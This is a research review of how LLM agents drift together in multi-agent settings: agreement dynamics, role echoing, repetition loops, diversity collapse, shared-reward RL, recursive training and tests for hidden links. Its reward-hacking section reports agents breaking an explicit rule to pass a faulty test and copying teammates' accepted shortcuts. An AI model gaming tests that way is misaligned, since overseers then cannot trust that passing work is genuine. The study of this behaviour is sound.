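*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how agreement develops over ten rounds of discussion. Two copies of a model received opposing personas and discussed a choice between two options. After each message, the copy that wrote it also stated its choice, which the software hid from the other copy. The analysis covered three open-weight models and included only conversations that began in disagreement.

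Across many conversations, the share of pairs in agreement followed a simple Markov process, in which the chance of agreement in the next round depends only on whether the pair agrees now. If a disagreeing pair comes to agree with probability b, and an agreeing pair splits with probability a, the share in agreement after t rounds is

p(t) = b/(a + b) · [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

For example, if b is 0.15 and a is 0.05, 15 per cent of pairs agree after one round, 50 per cent after five and 67 per cent after ten. The share eventually levels off at 75 per cent. The fitted process missed the actual share by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for a constant rate. Taking the previous two rounds into account reduced the error only to 6.3 points.

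The total can follow a regular curve even if individual pairs do not behave this way. The curve in the example would be the same if a quarter of pairs never agreed and each of the others had a 20 per cent chance per round of reaching permanent agreement. Simhi and colleagues estimated a and b from the switches they observed, which is a stronger test than fitting the curve.

They also trained a simple classifier to read agreement from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. Within a single conversation, this reading reversed direction on more than half of the turns, although the stated choices changed much less often. Random sampling can't explain the reversals, because the models always produced their most likely text. But when averaged over many conversations, the reading followed the rise in stated agreement reasonably well in 11 of 15 combinations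 of model and dataset.

When an agent switched to its partner's side, its internal reading at first differed from that of agents that had agreed from the start, but the difference shrank over the next three turns. Simhi and colleagues conclude that models express agreement before their internal representations fully reflect it. Another possible reason for the lag is that an agent that has just switched, unlike one that agreed from the start, still has its own arguments for the other side in its context.

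### Agents that drop their roles

An agent can also take on its partner's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) tested this with customer and seller agents negotiating over hotel rooms, cars and business supplies. They ran more than 2,500 conversations across 66 configurations, pairing 22 versions of the customer agent with three of the seller. In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like hotel staff and put together a package, which the hotel agent then accepted.

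Rates of echoing varied widely between models and tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 2 to 10 per cent. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 17 per cent when buying supplies to 58 per cent when buying a car. A judge model identified the cases and agreed with human reviewers 91.1 per cent of the time, so most of the cases behind the lowest rates may be judging errors.

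Echoing would be easy to miss in deployment, because 93 per cent of all conversations still ended in a completed deal. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Most deals closed in fewer than ten turns per agent, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in much longer negotiations.

Most of the remedies had little effect. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 37.7 per cent for those that did not. More reasoning made no further difference. Telling customer agents that they represented only the customer's interests helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed at about the same rate. Reminding agents of their identity every few turns disrupted the conversation.

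The most promising remedy made agents state their role in a separate field with every message. The rate with this format was 9 per cent, but the test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Technical problems kept out the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate of all, so the 9 per cent can't be compared directly with the averages above.

Some echoing may be a return to the model's usual behaviour rather than an effect of its partner. Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training may emphasise business roles. A model trained to help people might start offering hotel rooms whatever its partner says, because this is closer to how it usually behaves. Pairing two customer agents would help to separate the two explanations, because neither would have a seller to copy.

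### Repetition loops

Some conversations end with both models repeating the same text. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B without any instructions. Each model read only the other's last output and added up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The 50 conversations each started from a different sentence, and 35 became repetitive within 25 turns. One began with a sentence about railway stations at night and ended in a list of local shops and services that the writer liked to visit.

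The design makes loops hard to escape because once an output consists of one repeated phrase, that phrase is the next model's entire context, and the most likely continuation is more repetition. If every conversation had the same chance of falling into a loop on each turn and never left it, 35 out of 50 would imply a chance of about 4.7 per cent per turn, and 91 per cent would be looping after 50 turns.

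Both models were base models, which continue text and have no training in holding a conversation, so it is unclear whether chat models with a full conversation history would fall into the loops as often. Maiti and colleagues also report no comparison with a single model reading its own output, so the loops may not have required two models.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known example of how such conversations end is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, conversations between copies of the model repeatedly moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

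Other models do this too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used a judge model to assign conversations to six phases, the last two of which correspond to the bliss state. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The pattern occurs in models from several developers, but models from the same developer can differ.

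One explanation, which Ko and Geiping attribute to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that each agent returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone. If every message were 10 per cent warmer than the last, the tone would be 6.7 times as strong after 20 messages. This would be a form of selection, consistent with an end state that recurs across runs and differs between models. But amplification does not always occur, since the neutral discussants in Ko and Geiping's experiment settled at a stable position on each topic and did not become steadily more extreme.

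Another possible explanation is the subject of the conversation. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that a single model, without a partner, will describe subjective experience when its prompt keeps directing its attention to its own processing. Two copies of a model with no task may direct each other's attention the same way by discussing what they are. This could explain why they talk about consciousness, but not why they then turn to gratitude and symbols.

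Ko and Geiping discuss a third idea, that without a human to respond to, a model falls back on whatever character its training reinforced most. This idea allows for differences between models, but it is hard to test unless someone can identify that character before the conversation starts.

These explanations are compatible, because training could create the initial bias, self-reference could provide the subject, and mutual amplification could make the bias grow. An experiment could test amplification by replacing one agent with a script whose warmth stays constant. If the other agent still reached the bliss state, mutual amplification would not be necessary.

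### Separate groups with the same ideas

Long conversations can also make separate groups more alike. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had small groups of agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3, discuss a research topic and write one proposal. They ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics.

They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different ideas in a set. It starts from a table of the similarities between all n proposals, divided by n. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of this table, the score is

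V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Fifty identical proposals score 1, and fifty completely unrelated ones score 50. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4.

Each session produced only one proposal, so sessions on the same topic are effectively repeat runs of the same experiment. These sessions typically scored only about 2 to 3.5 out of a possible 50 for variety. So little variety between separate groups suggests selection towards ideas the model already favours rather than neutral drift.

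The agents' personas made a large difference. Across all topics together, groups of first-year PhD students scored 8.1 and groups of experts from different fields scored 4.6. A judge model rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9 for the students'.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to authority, and the transcripts offer some support for this. In groups with a leader, agents opened with deferential phrases such as "building on" in about 61 per cent of sessions and with open disagreement in fewer than 1 per cent. But these groups scored 6.9 for variety, the second highest of the five types, even though the paper says their ideas collapsed. When nobody led the discussion, senior personas produced slightly more variety than junior ones.

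The paper's main proposed remedy is the nominal group technique, an established method for human meetings in which everyone writes down ideas alone before discussing them. Sessions that used it began with more varied ideas than ordinary discussions, but their final proposals were less varied in an experiment in the paper's appendix. With senior researchers, the average score within a topic was 2.67 after separate writing and 3.13 after open discussion, and separate writing scored lower on all 20 topics. With PhD students, the scores were 2.20 and 2.24, and the difference was not significant.

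These results can both be true, because one concerns ideas within a session and the other compares the outcomes of different sessions. In an open discussion, the first agent's idea can steer the whole group, so different groups may settle on different ideas. When agents write separately, each group gets several independent samples from the same model, so the idea that the model produces most often is more likely to prevail. If each agent picks that idea with probability 0.6, a group that follows its first speaker chooses it 60 per cent of the time, while a majority of three independent agents chooses it 65 per cent. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two formats also differed in when the leader took part.

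Having agents write separately can't remove a preference they already share, but mixing models may weaken it. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked together in the role of PhD students, their proposals had an average diversity score of 3.40 within a topic, compared with 2.75 for groups that used only DeepSeek-V3. The mixed groups produced more varied proposals on 19 of the 20 topics.

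## How does shared feedback push models in the same direction?

Mixing models gives less protection against correlated drift if the same feedback has shaped all of them. Feedback used in training changes how a model responds in every later conversation. Feedback that agents read but are not trained on, such as a test result or an upvote on a social network of agents, affects only the agents that have it in their context.

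### Training on a shared reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human raters, from a model trained to predict their ratings or from an automatic check. A model trained only to maximise its average score would end up always giving its highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that this would happen even if the score perfectly measured what people want.

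To avoid this, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x, training then tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y|x) is the trained model's probability and r(x,y) is the reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting one. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the starting model, and is unrelated to the majority force.

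The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to one. At the optimum, every answer satisfies

r(x,y) − β(ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for ln π(y|x) gives ln π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials then gives

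π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. J is strictly concave, so it has only one optimum. This optimum still gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could have given, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also proves.

The rescaling cancels when two answers a and b are compared:

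ln[π*(a|x) / π*(b|x)] = ln[π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] + (r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β

The log-odds of a over b therefore rise by the reward gap divided by β. This shift doesn't depend on the starting model, so it is the same for every model trained with the same reward and β. If the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5, the log-odds rise by 2, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The table shows how this changes the probability of the rewarded answer when there are only two answers.

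| Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | +0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | +0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |

All four models move in the same direction, but judged only by probabilities, the feedback might seem to have had little effect on the first and last. Setting β to 1 would halve the shift in log-odds without changing its direction. The reward acts as selection, because knowing which answer scores higher is enough to predict which way all the models will move.

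Developers rarely share an entire reward function, but their rewards can overlap. Suppose each developer's reward gap on a question is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, and that the two parts vary equally from question to question. The log-odds shifts of any two developers' models then have a correlation of 0.5, whatever value of β each developer chose. Korbak and colleagues give one reason to expect some overlap. Most of the studies they reviewed hired raters only in the United States, or only in the United States and Southeast Asia. The overlap is unlikely to be complete, since raters agreed with one another on only 68 per cent of comparisons in one of these studies and 72 per cent in another.

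### Reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayesian updating, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues make this precise by treating the reward as the logarithm of the probability that an answer is acceptable. The trained model's probabilities are then the starting model's probabilities conditioned on the answer being acceptable.

For example, suppose raters approve answer a 90 per cent of the time and answer b 30 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the odds of the model giving answer a rather than b triple, so a probability of 0.20 for answer a rises to 0.43. With β = 0.5, the odds rise ninefold and the probability becomes 0.69, the same as if two independent raters had approved the answer. A low β therefore has the effect of counting one verdict several times, as a reader does when mistaking copies for independent sources.

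The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty preserves some of the variety in a model's answers, but the resulting drift may still be wrong, since raters may reward flattery. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory is incomplete. For instance, it doesn't explain why the average reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

### Why training departs from the formula

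The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, but developers usually stop training well before that point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it is common to train for only a few passes through the prompts, because a model trained for longer can exploit flaws in the reward. The penalty is also often tiny. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) set β to 0.001 in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*. At that value, the formula would multiply the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰ for a reward gap of 1, so in practice the length of training matters far more than the penalty.

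According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. The Bayesian result probably doesn't hold exactly for training that stops early, though the difference may not matter much in practice.

Models that share a reward can end up far apart if training stops early, because they learn at different speeds. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward across the starting model's answers. A model whose answers nearly all get the same score has a low V and so learns slowly. In a simple case with two answers, exact gradients and no penalty, raising the log-odds by 2 takes about eight times as long from a probability of 0.01 as from 0.50.

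Random sampling makes this worse. Liu and colleagues drew five answers to each problem and scored each one relative to the group's average. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving the rewarded answer, that answer appears in only 5 per cent of groups. In the rest, all five answers score the same, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. If the chance starts at 50 per cent, 94 per cent of groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers.

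The choice of prompts also matters, because the reward function scores only the model's own answers to the training prompts. Two developers could use the same reward function, one on coding questions and the other on medical ones, and the effect on any other question would depend on how each model generalises.

Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several small models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The most helpful reward model differed between starting models. But one of the less accurate reward models, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the highest reward variance in every starting model, and its own scores rose the most when models were trained on it. These gains did not carry over to the separate reward model the researchers used to measure quality. A flawed reward can therefore push several models in the same direction quickly without making them better.

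*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that several ways of coding the KL penalty do not produce the intended gradient. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, a model that can't represent the optimum exactly may concentrate on only some of the right answers. Two models trained with the same reward might then settle on different right answers.

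*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, but that the penalty keeps valid answers unlikely if they were unlikely under the starting model. This drawback varies by task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with a penalty of β = 0.3 found a right answer within eight attempts on 83 per cent of problems in one task and 21 per cent in another. Replaying earlier correct solutions instead of using a penalty gave 80 and 82 per cent respectively.

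### Models that train on each other's outputs

Models can also change each other's weights without sharing a reward, because developers train new versions on web text that other models have written. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) studies this process in a set-up where each developer has some private data and some public data that all developers share. At every update, each developer trains its model on a mixture of this data and text that all the current models have just produced.

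Their theory covers linear regression, in which a model is a set of coefficients fitted to data. In the simplest case, two models each estimate one number. From their original data alone, the first would estimate 0 and the second 10. If half of each training mixture comes from the pool, which averages 5, the estimates move to 2.5 and 7.5. The pool still averages 5, so the estimates stay there apart from sampling noise.

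Both models train on the same pool, so its sampling noise moves them by the same amount. If each pool's average has sampling variance v, the variance of the models' shared movement levels off at v/3, because the original data keep pulling them back. Without any original data, both models jump to 5 and then undergo neutral drift in their weights, moving together while the variance of their position grows by v at each update, without limit.

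In the general version, each model's expected coefficients become a weighted mix of the coefficients implied by every developer's original data. A model can therefore benefit from private data that its developer never had, and can lose a bias caused by gaps in its own data.

Vu and colleagues tested this with pairs of small language models. Each pair started as two copies of the same pretrained model. They then trained one on science questions and the other on school mathematics, with text from books as the shared public data. The table gives the average similarity between the embeddings of two Llama models' outputs before and after 15 updates.

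| Text to complete | At the start | No text from the pool | Half from the pool | All from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The column with no text from the pool is an independent baseline. On books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even without the pool, because both models trained on the same public text. Drawing half the data from the pool raised it only a little further. On science and mathematics, the models grew apart without the pool and more alike with it, so the pool's effect is much clearer there.

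Some of this convergence was useful. The science model's prediction error on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4 when half the data came from the pool, and rose to 2.5 when none did. But the mathematics model's error on its own subject rose from 1.2 to 1.9 when all the data came from the pool. The models exchanged data more directly than they would on the web, because they wrote the pool by completing prompts from the private datasets. The updates included no new human text, though such text might have slowed the convergence.

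Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems at the same time. The models shared information during training in one of three ways. Each model could train on its partner's complete answers, use its partner's scores when evaluating its own answers, or use a correct answer from its partner only when all its own attempts had failed.

Borrowing after failure worked best, raising the two models' accuracy by 17.9 and 25.3 percentage points, compared with 16.9 and 21.5 when each trained alone. Sharing all answers gave lower average accuracy than training alone. It also reduced the variety of the stronger model's outputs and moved the weaker model further from its starting point. Sharing scores changed training little, because a partner's scores affect how strongly a model learns from its own answers but don't give it new ones.

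Liu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the one-point gain for the first model could easily be chance. When a Llama model trained alongside a Mistral model, borrowing added 10 to 30 points on several question-answering benchmarks. But the scoring counted right answers in the wrong format as wrong, so some of this gain may come from learning the format. The main comparison measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the models also came to reason or write alike.

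### Feedback that agents only read

Feedback in the context can change a model's behaviour within minutes, without retraining. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 submissions. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade getting round the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore pass only by taking a forbidden shortcut.

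Only 7 per cent of agents took the prohibited shortcut when they worked alone. In the next experiment, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and could read a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round. The software marked each submission "accepted" or "rejected" according to whether it passed the tests, so it accepted shortcuts and rejected legitimate work. After seeing a teammate's accepted shortcut, 94 per cent of agents took the shortcut themselves, compared with 4 per cent of agents whose record contained only legitimate work.

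These two figures don't isolate influence, because agents weren't randomly assigned to see a shortcut. All members of a team worked on the same problem, and a problem that tempts one agent will probably tempt the others, so the problem is a common cause of the shortcut in the record and the next agent's decision. Vaid dealt with this in later experiments by writing the record in advance and changing one feature at a time. The table shows how often agents broke the rule with different numbers of accepted shortcuts in the planted record, and how much the first shortcut raised the log-odds of breaking it.

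| Model | None | One | Three | Log-odds shift from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 1.9 |

The effect remained large, but GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 44 per cent of the time without seeing an accepted shortcut, far above the 4 per cent in the live teams. Differences between problems therefore probably explain part of the gap between 4 and 94 per cent.

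The shifts also differ between models, unlike the ideal shift from a shared reward. Claude Opus 5.5 did not shift, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted shortcut. It was the only Anthropic model tested, and the ranking of models may depend on the task. Vaid notes a 2026 study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

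### What the grader's approval adds

When an agent sees that a shortcut was accepted, it gets a method that works and evidence that the method is allowed. Vaid's experiments partly separate these two effects. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read only a sentence saying that work passing the tests is accepted, 30 broke the rule. In teams with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 out of 68 did. Neither group had seen a shortcut, so the promise of approval was probably enough to cause many of the first violations.

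The live teams' instructions included the same sentence, and 33 per cent of agents broke the rule in the first round. If the agents had decided independently, about 80 per cent of the teams of four and almost all the teams of 16 would have had an accepted shortcut in their records by the second round. The true shares were probably lower, since violations are likely to cluster on particular problems, but even in a large team one violation is enough to expose every other agent to the shortcut.

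Withdrawing approval reduced copying but didn't stop it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of agents that copied the shortcut fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 shortcuts. But a rejected shortcut still shows how to pass a test that honest work can't pass, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record broke the rule.

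Agents often mentioned the acceptance when explaining their decisions, but a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Vaid also looked for a sense of permission in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0 matched an agent working alone and 1 matched an agent told that it could break the rule. Agents that saw an accepted shortcut scored 0.49, and those that saw the same shortcut without a label scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so changing the labels gave better evidence that approval matters.

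### Networks and warnings

To see how far one violation could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read the unlabelled previous submissions of six neighbours. One planted agent always took the shortcut, and 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first of two problems, the share of agents breaking the rule rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted shortcut to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one rule-breaking neighbour, 44 per cent broke the rule, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

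On the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. The spread depends heavily on the problem, and two problems are too few to say how often it would happen elsewhere. Agents can also influence each other without copying. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents broke the rule after reading the work of six honest teammates that had all failed the test, but none did in small teams with an empty record. Seeing honest work fail may push agents towards a shortcut that nobody has shown them.

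Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of rule-breaking. In the networks where the 64 honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 per cent of agents were breaking the rule after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. In smaller teams whose records had no labels, one warning in the team chat cut violations from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record contained one shortcut among six submissions, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule if there was no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two.

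Timing and placement made a large difference. Once the software had accepted the shortcut, 82 per cent of agents broke the rule despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the shortcut had no label. When an honest agent left a note in the record instead of the chat, it had almost no effect. Vaid recommends warning a team before the system accepts any work, and accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

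The feedback's effect depended on whether it stayed in the context. Agents that had seen a shortcut accepted earlier in the same conversation broke the rule on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, even though the new record was empty. Agents that had started with an empty record broke it 32 per cent of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer could still make the change permanent by training later models on the team's accepted work, because the grader's approval would then act as a reward. Vaid leaves open whether such training would cause lasting misbehaviour.

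## How can one work out what conditioning alone predicts?

Shared prompts, other agents' messages and accepted shortcuts all change an agent's behaviour through its context. A researcher who suspects a further link between agents must first work out how much their contexts alone would make their behaviour drift together. "Expected from conditioning alone" can mean three things, and the same behaviour can be expected in one sense but not in another.

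In a full-context prediction, each output follows from everything the agent received. In a summary prediction, it follows from a short description of the context, such as how many contacts agree. In a Bayesian prediction, the agent moves as far as a Bayesian reasoner would.

Suppose an agent reads five messages saying that a program is safe to release, and then agrees 95 per cent of the time. Fresh copies that read the same thread also agree 95 per cent of the time, so the full-context prediction holds. In other threads with five messages in favour, the agent agrees only 80 per cent of the time, so the number of messages doesn't fully explain its answer. In the original thread, four of the messages are copies of the first, whose author is right 70 per cent of the time. A Bayesian who started with even odds and knew about the copying would put the probability that the program is safe at 70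 per cent.

| Prediction | What a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Full context | Something outside the logged contexts affects the outputs |
| Summary | The summary omits something that matters, or the step from one agent to the group is wrong |
| Bayesian | The agent gives the evidence too much or too little weight, or the researcher has misjudged its prior or its sources |

Drift suggests a hidden link only when the full-context prediction fails. Violating the Bayesian standard is not enough. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question repeatedly, for example, its early shift violated that standard even though the only answers in its context were its own.

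### The probability of a transcript

Let y₁ to y_T be the outputs in a transcript, in order, and let c_t be the context of the agent that wrote y_t. This context can include earlier outputs as well as outside material, such as a user's instructions. If the outside material is fixed, the probability of the whole transcript is

P(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁ | c₁) × p(y₂ | c₂) × … × p(y_T | c_T)

where each p belongs to the model that wrote that output. The rules of probability always allow a product in which each output depends on everything that came before it. This formula makes the stronger claim that once c_t is known, nothing else about the other agents helps to predict y_t.

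*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) writes the probability of a series of interacting model calls as a product of conditional probabilities. In one example, two agents play Twenty Questions. The probability of a game is the probability of the first question, times the probability of the answer given that question and the secret concept, and so on. Tool calls fit the same scheme, and a tool with random results adds its own terms to the product.

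The formula allows for strong influence. Suppose one agent approves a plan with probability 0.6, and a second agent, after reading that verdict, approves with probability 0.9 if the first approved and 0.3 if it rejected. Both approve with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The second agent approves with probability 0.66 overall. If the verdicts were independent, both agents would approve with probability 0.6 × 0.66 ≈ 0.40, and the difference comes entirely from conditioning.

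If the weights stay fixed and the software draws each output independently, the formula holds by construction. If it fails, either the log is incomplete or one of these conditions is false. The simplest example of an incomplete log is one that omits a memory file that several agents read.

The model itself may also have changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, system prompt changes and quantization (storing the weights less precisely) among the changes a deployed model can undergo. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave different output probabilities from the weights Meta released. Providers often offer a fixed version of a model, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), users have no practical way to check that it stays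 the same.

A fault in the software that runs a model can change the behaviour of many agents at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Agents that used the affected service could have drifted together without any change in their logged contexts.

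### The replay test

The formula leads to two tests, which are derivations rather than published results. In the replay test, the researcher gives the logged contexts to fresh copies of the model and compares their answers with the originals. If the log is complete and the model hasn't changed, each original answer is another draw from p(y | c), so it should look like the replays.

For yes-or-no answers, let x_t be the original answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and let p̂_t be the share of R fresh copies that say yes in the same context. The difference between the originals and the replays, in standard errors, is

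z = Σ(x_t − p̂_t) / √[(1 + 1/R) Σ p_t(1 − p_t)]

The researcher estimates p_t from the replays, and the 1/R term allows for sampling error in that estimate. Suppose an agent has logged 400 decisions, and ten fresh copies say yes about 30 per cent of the time in each context. The expected number of yeses is 120, with a standard error of √(1.1 × 400 × 0.21), or 9.6. If the agent said yes 160 times, the excess is about 4.2 standard errors.

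The calculation remains valid even though later contexts contain earlier answers. If the formula holds, x_t − p_t averages zero whatever came before it, so the differences are uncorrelated and their variances add. A link that makes some answers more likely and others less likely can still be hidden in the total, because the effects can cancel. Splitting the log by agent, date and topic helps to find such links.

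Comparing longer answers requires a measure of distance. Gao and colleagues compare two sets of texts by counting the positions at which their tokens match, then repeatedly shuffle the source labels to estimate the difference expected by chance. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. The test requires several answers per prompt from each source, but a log usually contains only one original answer per context.

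Ranking the answers avoids this problem. With 19 replays per context, there are 20 answers including the original, and the researcher calculates how far each is, on average, from the other 19. If the formula holds and there are no ties, the original has a 1 in 20 chance of being the most distant. Over 400 contexts this should happen about 20 times, and a count of 40 would be 4.6 standard errors above that.

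A stricter version also replays the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched between the original run and the check when both used the same seed. Their method could almost perfectly distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original after 300 tokens of output.

Even with a shared seed, the match is rarely perfect. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is processing. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, even though every run used the most likely token at each step. Some models send each token to only some of their parts, and other requests in the same batch can affect which parts process it.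 Two agents in the same batch are therefore not strictly independent, though the effect on their decisions is probably small.

Replays also have to use the same model that produced the original answers. If the provider has updated it since, the new answers will differ even if the log was complete. A researcher can check for updates by sending the same few prompts throughout the study. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that the probabilities of the returned tokens can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, but only some services provide these probabilities.

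### The residual test

Replaying each agent separately can't detect shared randomness. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) had different models sample from the same source of randomness, because this can make comparisons more efficient. The same could happen by accident if an operator gave every agent the same seed. Suppose two agents each say yes whenever a shared random number falls below 0.8. They both say yes 80 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent if they drew separate numbers. Each agent's own rate is 80 per cent either way, so replaying them separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

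The residual test compares the agents' joint answers with the product of their separate probabilities. If two agents each have a 0.8 probability of saying yes, both should say yes in 64 per cent of trials. Over 1,000 independent trials, this figure has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. If both say yes in 70 per cent of trials, the result is about four standard errors above the prediction.

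The excess could mean that the agents are linked, but it could also mean that 0.8 is the wrong probability. Two independent agents at 0.837 would also both say yes 70 per cent of the time. To separate these explanations, the researcher calculates each agent's residual, e = x − p, which is its actual answer minus its predicted probability. If the answers are independent and the probabilities are right, the product e₁e₂ averages zero, with a standard error of

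√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) / n]

over n trials. In the example, this is 0.16/√1,000, or about 0.005. If each agent says yes in 80 per cent of trials and both do in 70 per cent, the average product is 0.06, almost 12 standard errors from zero. For two independent agents at 0.837, the expected average is only 0.037², or about 0.001. The product therefore detects the link more reliably than the simple count, and is less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities.

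If one agent has read the other's answer, its residual must be calculated from the probability for that context. In the approval example, the second agent's predicted probability is 0.9 or 0.3, depending on which answer it read. If its overall rate of 0.66 were used instead, ordinary influence would look like a hidden link.

With many agents, testing every pair produces false alarms. Two hundred agents form 19,900 pairs, and about 1,000 of these would pass a 5 per cent significance threshold by chance. A single test of the total number of agents showing the behaviour avoids this problem. In the earlier example of 200 coding agents that each skip a test with probability 0.25, a residual correlation of only 0.05 between agents would raise the standard deviation of the number skipping it from about 6 to about 20.

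A failed residual test doesn't identify the link, but the researcher can look for it by changing one suspected cause at a time. If giving every agent its own seed removes the excess, the shared seed was responsible. Neither test detects influence that travels through logged messages, even coded ones, because a fresh copy would respond to them as the original did.

### Measuring how an agent responds to its contacts

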